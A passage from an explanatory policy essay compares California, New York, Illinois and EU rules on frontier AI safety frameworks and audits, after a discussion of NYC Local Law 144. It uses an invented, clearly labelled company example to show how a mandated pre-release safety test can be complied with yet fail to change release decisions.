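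These were only potential violations, so the review doesn't give a rate of lawbreaking. The agency had much the same problem as the students. According to the Comptroller's summary, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), it had trouble identifying non-compliance when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post audits. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency agreed to most of the recommendations. Their firm sells these bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.

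Local Law 144 is a poor test of whether a legal requirement can work, because it let employers decide whether it applied to them, relied largely on complaints for enforcement, and did not require them to act on a bad result. A law without those weaknesses might work better.

### What the rules on frontier AI require

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about their catastrophic risks. These laws place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union has a voluntary code of practice for developers.

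| Rule | Date of effect | Publish | Test | Be audited | Act on a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Safety framework and a report on each new model | As the company's framework promises | No | As the framework promises |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Safety framework and other disclosures | As the framework promises | No | As the framework promises |
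| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 | Framework, model reports and audit results | As the framework promises | Yearly, for compliance | As the framework promises |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary; the underlying legal duties began on 2 August 2025 | Summaries, where needed to address the risks | Yes, usually with outside evaluators | No yearly compliance audit | Proceed only if the company finds the risk acceptable |

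California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the developer reviews its assessments when deciding whether to release a model, but the law doesn't name a test or set a passing score. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the final law left out the third-party audits that earlier proposals would have required.

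New York's law likewise requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk. These duties may become more specific, because the state's Department of Financial Services has broad powers to make further rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

Illinois went further by requiring an independent audit every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says that this duty begins on 1 January 2028 and that neither of the other two states has an equivalent. But the auditor assesses the developer's compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), so a company could pass by fully following a weak framework.

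According to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), Illinois also requires developers to send the state's emergency agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. They must also report critical safety incidents to the government within 72 hours. These duties give officials information that the public may not have, but they don't require a company to change a release.

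The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models that pose systemic risks, which are risks large enough to affect society as a whole. Signing the Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could begin enforcing these duties.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to a duty to act. Signatories decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and proceed with a model only if it meets that standard. They must also use independent outside evaluators. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes two exemptions, one for a model that is "similarly safe" to another that already complies and one for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator.

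All four rules let companies set much of their own standard. A company that promises only that it "may consider" a pause can keep that promise by briefly discussing one, and Stelling and colleagues found this kind of wording in most policies. Legally requiring companies to follow their frameworks could even encourage them to write vaguer ones.

The state laws avoid one of Local Law 144's problems, because it is easier to check whether a company has revenue above $500 million than whether a hiring manager gives a score more weight than an interview. But they still leave some discretion. The Illinois law, for example, requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model, so someone has to decide which changes are substantial.

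### Measuring the effect of a mandate

The three state laws wouldn't require the invented company's test, because one person receiving unsafe advice isn't a catastrophe as they define it. But suppose an invented law makes the company run all 400 conversations on every assistant it releases. The company must publish each score within 30 days of release, and an outside auditor checks once a year that it has done so.

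The company should then measure compliance, fidelity and changed decisions separately. The table compares the 20 release candidates from before the law with 20 more from after it took effect. The figures are invented. An alarm is still a score of more than four unsafe replies.

| Measure | Formula | Before the law | Under the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Scores published on time ÷ scores the law requires | No duty | 20 ÷ 20 = 100% |
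| Fidelity | Runs that followed every required step ÷ all runs | 12 ÷ 16 = 75% | 20 ÷ 20 = 100% |
| Decisions changed | Alarms followed by a change before release ÷ all alarms | 2 ÷ about 8 = 25% | 0 ÷ 8 = 0% |

The company has complied with the law, but the test no longer affects releases. The law's only deadline falls after release, so the teams hand the test to a compliance officer, who runs it once the committee has approved the launch. The officer uses the right scripts, and the auditor confirms that all 20 published scores are correct. By then, eight assistants that give too many unsafe replies have already been released.

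The law could instead require a result before the decision and a written response to every alarm. That would fix the timing, but the committee could still answer all eight alarms with "risk accepted". A regulator would have to read the reasons and check whether any referred to the failed conversations.

A ban on releasing any assistant that exceeds the limit would force decisions to change, but it would also give teams a stronger motive to manipulate the score. If a team can run the test five times and submit the best score, an assistant that gives unsafe advice in 2% of conversations has about a 40% chance of passing, compared with 10% in a single run. The regulator would need a record of every run, including those the team didn't submit.

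Measurement should begin before a law takes effect, or nobody will know what the law changed. This is especially important for frontier AI because the largest developers operate in all three states, and there may be no similar companies outside the laws to compare them with. A regulator could ask each developer to record its intended decision before seeing a test result, then compare how often results changed decisions before and after the law took effect.

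The invented company should also keep sending its anonymous questionnaire, because compulsory runs don't show what the teams think of the test. If compliance stays at 100% while the average acceptability score falls from 3.8 to 2.5, the teams may do only what the law requires and stop running the test if the law is repealed.
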